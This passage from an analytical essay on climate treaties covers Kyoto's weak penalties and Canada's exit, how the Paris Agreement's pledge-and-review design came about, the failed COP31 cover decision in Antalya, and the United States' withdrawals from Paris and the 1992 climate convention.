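Canada had ratified the protocol but was further from its target than the United States, which had not ratified it. Spain had the largest gap, but this was less of a problem because its target was part of the EU's shared target and other members could make up the difference.

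### A penalty that countries could avoid

In 2001 the parties agreed that a country that exceeded its allowance would have to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period, on top of whatever new cap it accepted. A country that emitted 100 tons too much by 2012 would owe 130 tons afterwards. The extra 30 percent worked like interest of about 5 percent a year, so that countries would not gain by putting off their cuts.

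The debt would have been very large for a country far behind its target. If Canada's emissions had stayed at their 2005 level throughout the first period and it had bought no allowances, its debt, including the extra 30 percent, would have been about twice its 1990 emissions. If it had then accepted the same cap for another five years, it would have had to cut its emissions by more than half or buy allowances to cover the difference.

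But Barrett points out that a country that missed its target could demand a looser cap for the next period, which would cancel the penalty, or miss the next target too and carry the penalty forward again. It could also refuse a new cap or leave the treaty. Kyoto relied on countries to punish themselves, whereas in the WTO steel dispute the European Union could punish the United States without its consent.

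The penalty was not even legally binding. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, binding consequences required an amendment, and the parties never adopted one.

They could also suspend a country's right to sell allowances. Barrett doubted that they would do this to a large seller, because the price would rise and hurt the countries that needed to buy. The Protocol's enforcement body did suspend Greece in 2008, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania and Ukraine in 2011, all for faulty emissions records, and restored their rights after they fixed the problem. So the threat was real, but correcting records is much cheaper than meeting a missed target.

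### Canada leaves

The Liberal government that took Canada into the Protocol never adopted policies strong enough to meet its target. In 2005 it predicted that emissions would be 45 percent above the target by 2010. The Conservatives took office in 2006 and said they would not try to meet the target, though they projected a smaller gap of about 34 percent.

On December 12, 2011, just after a UN climate conference in Durban, South Africa, Environment Minister Peter Kent announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He said that staying in would mean spending about $14 billion on foreign carbon credits, according to a Globe and Mail report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011). That is around $400 per Canadian. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* describes the sum as penalties, but the Protocol had no fines, and Canada would have spent the money on credits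 in order to comply.

Kent also argued that the treaty could not work because it did not bind the United States or China (IISD, 2011). It had not bound them when Canada ratified it in 2002 either, but Canada's governing party and the cost of compliance had changed since then.

According to UNFCCC (2014), the UN received Canada's notice of withdrawal on December 15, 2011, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, 16 days before the five-year period ended. If Canada had waited until January to give notice, it would still have been a party when the period ended. Because countries could keep buying allowances after 2012 to cover their emissions, nobody could establish before Canada left that it had broken its cap.

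Canada faced few consequences for leaving. Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, called the decision regrettable and reminded Canada of its duties under the 1992 convention, according to UN News' *Canada’s withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*. China also criticized the decision. But no country restricted trade with Canada, and the treaty offered no other benefit that the remaining parties could take away. Canada's one-year notice period also did not lead to a new bargain, unlike North Korea's 1993 notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

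### The second period

In Doha in December 2012, the parties agreed on new caps for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the Protocol but refused new caps, and Canada had nearly completed its exit. Most of the countries that accepted caps were European, and the few others included Australia and Kazakhstan.

The average target tightened from a cut of 3.3 percent in the first period to 19.5 percent in the second, according to *Collective Reciprocity*. The capped countries' share of world emissions fell from about 27 percent in 2005 to about 13 percent in 2012. The paper attributes the refusals to the stricter terms. That explanation does not fit Japan well, because Japan had announced in 2010, before the parties settled the terms, that it would accept no new Kyoto target under any conditions. Its stated objection was that the treaty left out the United States and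 China.

The Doha amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties, most of which had no cap and little reason to hurry. It entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period it covered. (*Collective Reciprocity* says that it never did.)

Although the United Nations still lists 192 parties to the Protocol, governments began looking for a replacement before the first caps expired. In Durban in 2011, they decided to negotiate an agreement that would cover all countries and to finish it by 2015.

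### Compliance and the effect on emissions

Almost every country that remained bound by a cap complied with it. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, used the final emissions and trading data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine, including Japan and Spain, emitted more than their caps allowed, and all nine covered the excess with allowances and credits. In 2008, Barrett had expected compliance to be much worse.

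But the caps required little of the group as a whole. Shishlov and his colleagues found that the 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tons a year less than their caps allowed, and estimated that 2.2 billion tons of this was hot air from the former communist countries. The recession that began in 2008 also cut emissions in many countries. Canada, the most obvious violator, had left before compliance was assessed. This fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues about shallow treaties.

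It is unclear whether the Protocol reduced emissions, because the countries that accepted caps might have cut emissions anyway. *Collective Reciprocity* compares 34 capped countries with a weighted mix of uncapped ones whose emissions followed a similar path before 2005. In a simple comparison, the capped countries' emissions were lower by 25 percent of their 1990 level. The difference disappears once the paper accounts for income and democracy. Rich democracies were more likely to accept caps, and their emissions would apparently have followed much the same path without caps.

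However, the margin of error for that estimate runs from a cut of about 16 percent to a rise of about 18 percent, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The same method does show that the Kigali Amendment reduced HFC emissions, which suggests that it can detect a treaty's effect, but the paper notes that HFCs may be easier to cut than greenhouse gases in general.

In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) found that the Kyoto Protocol had a modest effect. They studied what 40 countries emitted from 1995 to 2007 and each country's carbon footprint, meaning the emissions caused by everything its people consumed, including imports. To separate Kyoto's effect from that of a country's willingness to join treaties, they used membership in the International Criminal Court, which reflects a similar willingness but should not affect emissions directly.

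"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimates that taking on a Kyoto cap reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 percent but did not change its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from producing the goods it imports. Emissions from imports made up the difference, so the domestic cuts probably did little or nothing for the climate. The data end before the caps began, so the estimates reflect how countries behaved while preparing for them. Leakage, the shift of emissions to other countries, may have been larger or smaller once the caps applied.

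Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which limited consumption, Kyoto allowed this because it counted only the emissions within each country's borders. A country that closed a steel mill and imported the steel could report a cut in emissions.

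## The Paris Agreement: near-universal membership without penalties, 2009 to 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own climate target and has no penalty for missing it. Governments turned to this design, known as pledge and review, after they failed to agree on one another's targets in Copenhagen in 2009.

### Copenhagen

In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to negotiate what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first emissions caps. Developing countries wanted new caps for rich countries only. The United States would not accept a treaty that bound it but not China, and China and India would not accept caps. More than a hundred heads of state and government came to Copenhagen for the final talks in December 2009, which were still deadlocked on their last scheduled day.

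That evening President Obama settled a short text with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The Copenhagen Accord endorsed the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, and rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Instead of negotiated caps, it had two blank tables for countries to fill in with their own figures by the end of January. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, partly because they had been shut out of the drafting. The conference worked by consensus, so it could only "take note" of the Accord.

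Governments then entered their figures in the tables. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level by 2020. China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent over the same period, and India offered 20 to 25 percent. The countries that sent in figures produced about 80 percent of the world's emissions, roughly three times the share that Kyoto's caps had covered in 2005.

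China and India had refused to let other countries set their emissions targets but were willing to set their own, so negotiators designed the next treaty around targets that each country chose for itself. In Warsaw in 2013, they asked every government to prepare a plan before the Paris conference two years later, and more than 180 countries had done so by the time the conference ended. The missed Toronto pledges of 1988 gave little reason to expect that countries would keep such promises, but nobody had found another way to get the largest emitters into one agreement.

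### What Paris requires

Each party must prepare a pledge, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. A party must also pursue policies aimed at meeting its pledge, and most parties must report on their emissions and progress every two years.

The pledge itself is not binding. It is recorded in a public registry outside the treaty. A government can promise a cap on emissions, slower growth in emissions or just a list of policies. A government that tries to meet its target and fails has not broken the treaty.

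Outside experts check each country's reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. A committee of twelve experts handles compliance, and Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a party fails to submit a pledge or a report, but its rules bar it from considering what the pledge contains.

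To take effect, the agreement needed ratification by at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. The United States and China, which together produced 38 percent, joined on the same day in September 2016. The treaty took effect that November, less than eleven months after its adoption, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol. By 2025 only Iran, Libya and Yemen had never joined.

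### A treaty that could bypass the Senate

The European Union and many vulnerable countries wanted binding targets. Obama could not accept them because he would have had to submit the agreement to the Senate, which was certain to reject it. When the Senate approved the 1992 climate convention, its Foreign Relations Committee stated on the record that any later agreement with binding targets and timetables would need the Senate's consent.

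American negotiators therefore needed the targets to be non-binding. The duties on reporting and finance could be binding because they largely extended those in the convention, which the Senate had already approved. Obama could then join without the Senate's approval, relying on existing laws such as the Clean Air Act to carry the agreement out. Some Republican senators disputed his authority to do so, but there was no vote in which they could block it.

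The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers noticed the word hours before the vote, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not join unless "shall" became "should". An official read out the change in a list of drafting corrections, and the conference adopted the treaty minutes later. If the hosts had treated it as a change of substance, other countries could have reopened other clauses.

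### Why China and India accepted

Since the Berlin Mandate of 1995, China and India had insisted that only rich countries should take on new obligations. In Paris they gave up that exemption but still refused to accept a cap on their emissions. China pledged that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and India pledged to cut emissions per unit of economic output by about a third from their 2005 level. Both pledges allowed total emissions to keep growing for years.

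The treaty also kept a weaker form of the old distinction between rich and developing countries. Its duties apply "in the light of different national circumstances", rich countries must provide finance, and developing countries get some flexibility in what they report.

China's interests had also changed. It had become the largest emitter, coal smoke was heavily polluting its cities, and its companies made most of the world's solar panels. In November 2014 Xi Jinping and Obama announced their countries' targets together, which made it harder for opponents in either country to argue that the other was doing nothing. Less had changed for India, which was much poorer and had a far smaller clean-energy industry. India's acceptance is therefore better evidence that countries joined because of the terms themselves.

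### Late pledges and modest targets

The current round of pledges, with targets for 2035, was due in February 2025. Only a small minority of parties, including Brazil and Britain, met the deadline. Later counts show how slowly the rest followed:

| Date | Parties with a new pledge |
| --- | --- |
| September 30, 2025 | 64 |
| August 31, 2026 | 154 |
| November 9, 2026 | 163 |

The first count comes from Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action* and the second from Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The third comes from an early draft of a summit text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The European Union's single pledge counts for 28 parties (its 27 members and the EU itself), which makes the jump between the first two counts look larger than it was. Now that the United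 States has left, 163 is about 84 percent of the remaining parties.

Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the Paris Agreement requires, but in July 2026 about a quarter of the parties were more than a year late. The compliance committee found that 45 countries had still not submitted a new pledge, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner*. Some had good reasons, such as Sudan's civil war. But Egypt, Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines, all among the 40 largest emitters, were also late. Twelve countries had not answered the committee's questions, and the committee could only invite them to its next meeting.

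Several large emitters set themselves easy targets. China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, which analysts consider easily achievable, according to The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that seemed weaker than their existing energy policies. If countries met targets like these, it would be hard to tell whether the treaty had led them to cut emissions more than they would have anyway.

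If countries carry out their pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 percent below their 2019 level, or 9 percent if poorer countries also get the help that some of their targets depend on. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of about 37 percent, and limiting it to 1.5°C would take about 60 percent, as The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* reports.

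### How far projected warming has fallen

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report each year with projections of warming by 2100:

| Report | Under current policies | If countries carry out their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the first two rows, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the third. One of the report's authors explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* that the pledge figure got worse in 2026 because the United States had left the agreement and UNEP had revised past emissions upward. UNEP stopped counting the American pledge and used the country's current policies instead, which narrowed the gap between the world's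 pledges and policies without any government doing more.

UN officials often compare these figures with much higher ones from before Paris. The November 2026 draft contrasts "more than 4 °C" in some earlier projections with 2.6°C today. This comparison is too generous, because the first number is based on few new policies and the second on every government meeting its pledges. A fairer comparison uses current policies at both dates. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, put warming under the policies of late 2015 at about 3.6°C, while UNEP now puts it at 2.8°C under current policies. The fall of 0.8°C is only approximate because the two groups use different methods, but it is still substantial.

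UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell by 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but 0.1°C of that drop came from a change in its method. UNEP also wrote that the new pledges under the agreement had "barely moved the needle".

Cheap clean technology explains much of the rest. The Nation credits the spread of solar panels and electric cars in China and Europe. Solar panels had already become about 80 percent cheaper between 2009 and 2015, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories, and would probably have kept getting cheaper without the agreement. Governments also had reasons of their own to use them, such as cleaner air and less imported fuel.

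The treaty's defenders reply that it shaped what governments and investors expected. UNEP claims that Paris played a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, argues in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that the agreement helped steer national policies. This is plausible, since a company is more likely to build a battery factory if it expects many governments to keep tightening their rules. But the claim is very hard to test because Paris, unlike Kyoto, has almost no non-members to compare with its members.

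Emissions have not yet clearly fallen, despite the change in the projections. They reached an estimated 58.4 billion tons in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than the year before, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Antalya

Turkey hosted COP31, the 31st annual conference under the climate convention, in Antalya in November 2026, and Australia led the negotiations. The United States did not attend. The conference ended on Sunday, November 22, more than 44 hours late, which made it the longest so far.

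Countries adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah. They agreed on rules for carbon markets and on moving the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries prepare for climate damage, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes some of the other results as fairly limited or procedural. The conference failed to adopt its cover decision, the "Antalya Pact", which would have summed up the summit's political message. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that this was the first such failure since Copenhagen.

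The main dispute was over whether the new text should include the words "fossil fuels". In Dubai in 2023 every country had agreed to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, and the EU and others wanted to repeat this. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations, later said that Saudi Arabia had insisted "these words must be out", according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026). The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but called for capturing billions of tons of carbon dioxide a year. At least 32 countries, including the EU's members, Britain and several climate-vulnerable states, rejected the draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

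The EU and its allies blocked the pact after Saudi Arabia and Russia had resisted the wording that would have won them over. The head of OPEC, the oil producers' group, replied that the draft referred to the whole Dubai agreement and that oil producers had been willing to accept it. India spoke for a group of developing countries that disliked what the draft said about rich countries' historical responsibility but would have let it pass.

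Other accounts put more of the blame on Europe. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia did accept a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to trade provisions. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely heavily on unnamed sources.

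Chatterjee and Kung also dispute the EU's claim that 130 countries backed it, because groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support its position. Fewer than 200 countries were at the talks, so both counts can be right only if they refer to different proposals, which they may. The European Commission says that 130 countries wanted to reaffirm existing commitments, while Chatterjee and Kung describe opposition to a new "roadmap" for phasing out fossil fuels. Many governments could have supported reaffirming the commitments while opposing the roadmap.

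The parties also disagreed about money. In 2025 they had agreed to triple the funding that helps poor countries adapt to climate change, but in Antalya they could not agree on which figure to triple, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a separate decision on cutting emissions, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The parties also postponed guidance on what future pledges should contain, and that guidance matters more to a system of pledge and review than another political declaration would have.

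### The consensus rule

The climate convention's parties need consensus for nearly every decision because they have never agreed on a voting rule. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they could not agree on the one in their draft procedures, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* explains, and they have applied the draft without it ever since. In practice, consensus means that nobody objects strongly enough to stop a decision.

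Whether an objection can block a decision depends partly on who makes it. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair adopted a package that turned the Copenhagen pledges into a formal UN decision over Bolivia's objection. No chair could plausibly have overruled the whole European Union in Antalya.

Critics usually complain that consensus lets a few oil exporters weaken every text. In Antalya it also let countries that wanted a stronger text reject a weak one. Only a year earlier, at COP30 in Brazil, the EU had accepted a final decision without the words "fossil fuels".

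Panama has proposed deciding by simple majority, while the Arab Group insists on consensus. Bowen complained that changing the rule also takes consensus, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. That is true of the procedural rules, but three quarters of the parties voting can amend the convention itself as a last resort. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed using that route to introduce voting. The parties put the proposal on hold on the first day in Antalya, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). Any amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it.

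On December 3, 2026, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes intended to give the summits more continuity. The changes leave the consensus rule in place, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). Stiell has defended the rule by pointing out that it produced the Paris Agreement.

Voting would probably change what countries declare at summits more than what they emit. Under the ozone treaty, outvoted countries could lose trade or funding by leaving. A majority in Antalya could have written fossil fuels into the pact, but Saudi Arabia could then have ignored it without penalty. The deadlock also did little immediate damage. Each government sets its own pledge without needing the others' approval, so the pledges stayed in force when the pact failed.

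## The United States leaves the climate treaties, 2017 to 2026

The United States is the only country that has left the Paris Agreement, and it has done so twice. It has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 climate convention, which no other country has tried to do.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| June 1, 2017 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave Paris |
| November 4, 2019 | The United States gives notice |
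| November 4, 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| January 20, 2021 | President Biden accepts the agreement again |
| February 19, 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| January 27, 2025 | The UN receives a second notice |
| January 7, 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the climate convention |
| January 27, 2026 | The second exit from Paris takes effect |
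| February 27, 2026 | The UN receives notice of withdrawal from the convention |
| February 27, 2027 | Withdrawal from the convention is due to take effect |

The dates up to 2021 come from a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The dates of the later notices come from two United Nations documents, both titled *United States of America* (2025 and 2026).

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then requires one year's notice. The agreement took effect for the United States on November 4, 2016, so the earliest Trump could give notice was November 4, 2019, and he did so that day. The exit took effect a year later, one day after the election he lost to Joe Biden. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was outside the agreement for 107 days.

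The three-year waiting period kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term. It had ended by the time he returned to office in 2025, so leaving then took one year.

### The order to leave 66 bodies

Trump's order of January 7, 2026, followed a review of every international organization and treaty that the United States belonged to. The full list of withdrawals is in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Besides the climate convention, it includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and the International Renewable Energy Agency. It also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the UN's agency for women.

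Some of the 66 are offices or forums, not treaties. Trump defined withdrawal from the UN bodies as no longer taking part in or funding them, as far as the law allowed. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that this did not quite amount to a decision to formally leave the convention. That decision became clear seven weeks later, when the UN received notice of the withdrawal.

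The United States remains a party to the convention until February 2027, so it could have sent negotiators to Antalya. In 2025 it had already skipped the summit in Brazil and failed to submit the emissions inventory that the convention requires (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*). Biniaz and Galbraith therefore expect little practical change when the withdrawal takes effect. The first Trump administration, by contrast, stayed in the convention and, in their view, took part constructively.

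### The administration's reasons

In 2017 Trump argued that Americans would lose jobs under the Paris Agreement while China and India kept building coal plants. He said he would try to negotiate better terms, and the leaders of France, Germany and Italy replied the same day that the agreement could not be renegotiated.

In 2026 Trump's officials complained less about other countries' emissions and more about international institutions in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes the 66 bodies the country was leaving as contrary to American security, prosperity or sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them wasteful, badly run and captured by hostile interests, according to AP. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations* reports that he also accused them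 of promoting "progressive ideology". When the second exit from Paris took effect, a White House spokeswoman said the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and stifled growth, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Administration declares pristine Alaskan seafloor “open for business,” mocks environmental safeguards*.

The economic complaint is a weak reason for leaving, because Trump could have ignored the American target under Paris without penalty. Another reason Rubio gave explains the exit better. Freedman and colleagues report that he said the country would no longer lend these institutions the "legitimizing weight of our participation". Trump calls climate change a hoax, and a government that holds that view may want to weaken the treaty's standing as well as avoid its costs.

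### Whether a later president could rejoin

Under international law, the United States could return quickly. A country must belong to the convention before it can join Paris. It becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its acceptance with the UN, and a party to Paris 30 days after a further deposit. Nevitt and Patel calculate in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) that a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within 120 days.

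American law is less clear on whether the United States could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 approval. That vote was unopposed, but a new treaty would need 67 votes, which no climate agreement could get today.

Biniaz and Galbraith argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to American membership survives withdrawal. Because the Senate did not limit its consent to one unbroken period of membership, they say, a later president could rely on it to rejoin unless the Senate repealed it. Nevitt and Patel agree. Scientific American and Grist report that other lawyers hold that the consent lapsed when Trump left. No court has ever decided the question, according to Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University (Schonhardt, 2026, *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*).

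Whether Trump could lawfully leave the convention on his own is disputed. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving a treaty takes the same level of approval as joining it. Under this rule, Trump needed the consent of Congress or of two thirds of the Senate. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said in January that it was considering a lawsuit on these grounds (Volcovici, 2026, *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*).

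A lawsuit challenging the withdrawal from the climate convention would probably fail. In 1979, when senators challenged President Carter's termination of a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty alone. A lower court dismissed a challenge to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty withdrawal in 2002. A plaintiff would also have to show a specific injury, which is hard because the convention does not require the United States to cut emissions. Nevitt and Patel expect that judges' reluctance to rule on such cases would also protect a president who rejoined.

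Republicans tried to prevent the United States from rejoining. In January 2026 Senator John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced the No Climate Treaties Act, according to DiGiacomo-Rapp's *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals* (2026). The bill would require a two-thirds Senate vote to join or rejoin any climate agreement and restrict federal spending on agreements without one, according to The Washington Times (2026). But it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats, according to Argus Media. In Restoration News' *Experts Agree Trump Should Permanently Defeat the Paris Climate Treaty*, energy lobbyist Tom Pyle had suggested that Trump submit the Paris Agreement itself to a Senate vote. A defeat there would have made it politically harder for the next president to rejoin by signature.

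Biniaz and Galbraith have the better argument on the text of the 1992 resolution, so a later president can probably return. But such an easy return would give other countries little assurance, because the next president could leave again. A new Senate vote would not solve this, since the Senate approved the convention without opposition and Trump still left it.

Congress could instead restrict withdrawal by law, as it did in 2023 for NATO, the Western military alliance. Such a law may not stop a president from withdrawing, however. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before the United States began leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory to observe military sites. The Justice Department replied that the rule interfered with the president's exclusive powers.

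### No other party has left

André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 summit, told reporters in Antalya on November 12, 2026, that no country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention, according to Meia Hora.

Argentina was the country most likely to follow. President Javier Milei shares much of Trump's politics, and his government was an early critic of the agreement. Argentina stayed in but relaxed its target. In late 2025 an environment official called a press conference to announce a new pledge, but the government never sent that pledge to the UN. It filed one in November 2026, around the start of the Antalya summit. La Nación's *Falta de ambición* reports that the new pledge caps emissions at 375 million tons in 2035, while the old one capped them at 359 million in 2030. The government presents this as a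 17 percent cut by measuring from 2007, when the country's emissions peaked.

Nobody can penalize Argentina for weakening its pledge, and even the old target was undemanding. Climate Action Tracker judged in July that Argentina could meet its 2030 target with existing policies, partly because a recession had reduced its emissions, according to Ámbito's *COP31 de Turquía*.

Argentina also had a commercial reason to stay. The European Commission announced in 2018 that the EU would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified Paris, and Argentina's trade bloc, Mercosur, spent years negotiating one with the EU. The fact that no other country left is therefore weak evidence of commitment to the treaty's aims, because membership requires almost nothing of a reluctant government and it may lose something by leaving.

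Several other members have weakened their climate policies since Trump's return. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the EU softened its plan to phase out gasoline cars, New Zealand lowered its target for methane and Brazil moved to expand offshore oil drilling. Canada abandoned its carbon charge on consumers and its plan to cap emissions from oil and gas. Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Waglé, told them that other countries retreat when the United States does. However, Canada's carbon charge was unpopular long before Trump's second term, and European carmakers had their own reasons to lobby for looser rules. Britain and Japan continued with their plans. The American exit may have made retreat easier, but the pattern is too uneven to show that it was the main cause.

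### Influence, money and warming

Diplomats disagree about whether the United States harmed the talks more by leaving or by attending. Under Democratic presidents it had pressed China and Saudi Arabia to take on more responsibility, and that pressure was missing in Brazil in 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *COP30*. Matt McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, suggests in Mother Jones' *Can the world address climate change without the US?* (2025) that the American absence at first relieved ambitious countries but may then have emboldened oil producers. But American delegates promoted coal at the talks during Trump's first term, and Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Gelles and Friedman that it was better for his second administration to stay away.

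The absence of the United States cannot explain all of the difficulty over fossil fuels. Biden's negotiators were present in Dubai in 2023, when countries agreed to move away from fossil fuels, and in Baku a year later, when Saudi Arabia resisted repeating that promise. China makes most of the world's clean-energy equipment but has not taken over the American role.

A philanthropist was able to replace American funding for the convention's secretariat, but could hardly replace American climate aid to poorer countries, which involves much larger sums every year. The United States normally pays about 20 percent of the core budget of the secretariat, which employs about 450 people in Bonn. When Trump withheld the contribution in 2025, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, covered the gap, as the journalist Somini Sengupta reported. In 2021 Biden promised $3 billion a year to help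 poorer countries adapt to climate change, if Congress approved it. Trump has stopped such funding and left the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C to global warming, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). That is a large effect for one country, but it is better attributed to dropping American climate policy than to leaving a treaty. Biden had pledged to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035. Trump repealed rules needed to reach that target, including the legal finding that underpins federal limits on greenhouse gases. He could have done so without leaving the Paris Agreement, and American emissions would then be much the same.

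### Promises of another return

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and days later 18 of their lawmakers traveled to COP31 in Antalya, according to Vanguard's *Triumphant Democrats descend on COP31 snubbed by Trump* (2026). They joined America Is All In, a coalition of governors, mayors and business leaders that brought about 120 delegates, more than many governments did. Both groups could attend only as observers.

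Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that the new Congress, with 260 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, could begin "paving the way towards rejoining the Paris Agreement", according to News' *America is not only back, we are all in* (2026). She also conceded that a full return would have to wait for a Democratic president in 2029. Congress cannot deposit an acceptance with the UN, Trump can veto its climate laws, and the Democrats are 11 senators short of the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. The new majority can investigate the administration's spending sooner. Representative Sean Casten of Illinois said the House would use that power to try to restore promised climate aid, according to Inside Climate News' *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks*.

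The delegates' harder task was to persuade other countries that a return would last. Ansari admitted in Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* that Democrats had called Trump's first term an aberration that would not recur, and that Trump then won again. Governments have to plan steel plants and power grids decades ahead, but over the past decade American membership has changed with every change of party in the White House.

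### Which states usually leave

Withdrawals are concentrated in a small number of treaties. In his 2005 article "Exiting Treaties", Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from 191 agreements since 1945, or about eight per agreement. He argues that a state can gain influence by leaving or threatening to leave, because the other parties may change the treaty to keep it in, or the state may set up a rival arrangement with like-minded states. Trump's 2017 announcement partly fits this account, since he asked for better terms but got none. The 2026 notice does not, because he asked for nothing.

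The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied departures from international organizations in "Hello, Goodbye" (2019). They collected data on 493 organizations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. Starting from existing explanations of why states join, they tested statistically whether domestic politics, features of the organization or relations between states best predicted which members would leave. Three factors stood out:

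- how far a state's preferences had diverged from those of the other members
- whether other members had already left
- how important the state was within the organization

Nationalism was not the main driver of withdrawals from international organizations, although commentators often blamed it for the British vote to leave the EU and for Trump's first withdrawals. These findings are useful to compare with the climate exits, but they are correlations, and members lose different things by leaving an organization than by leaving a treaty.

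The United States in 2026 is a good example of diverging preferences, because its government rejected the purpose of a treaty that almost every other state supported. No other government has followed it out of the climate treaties so far, contrary to the finding that withdrawals encourage further withdrawals. It may be too early to judge, since the US exit from the convention has not yet taken effect, but a government that wanted to follow could have given notice at any time since 2025. Other governments have probably stayed because membership places little burden on them.

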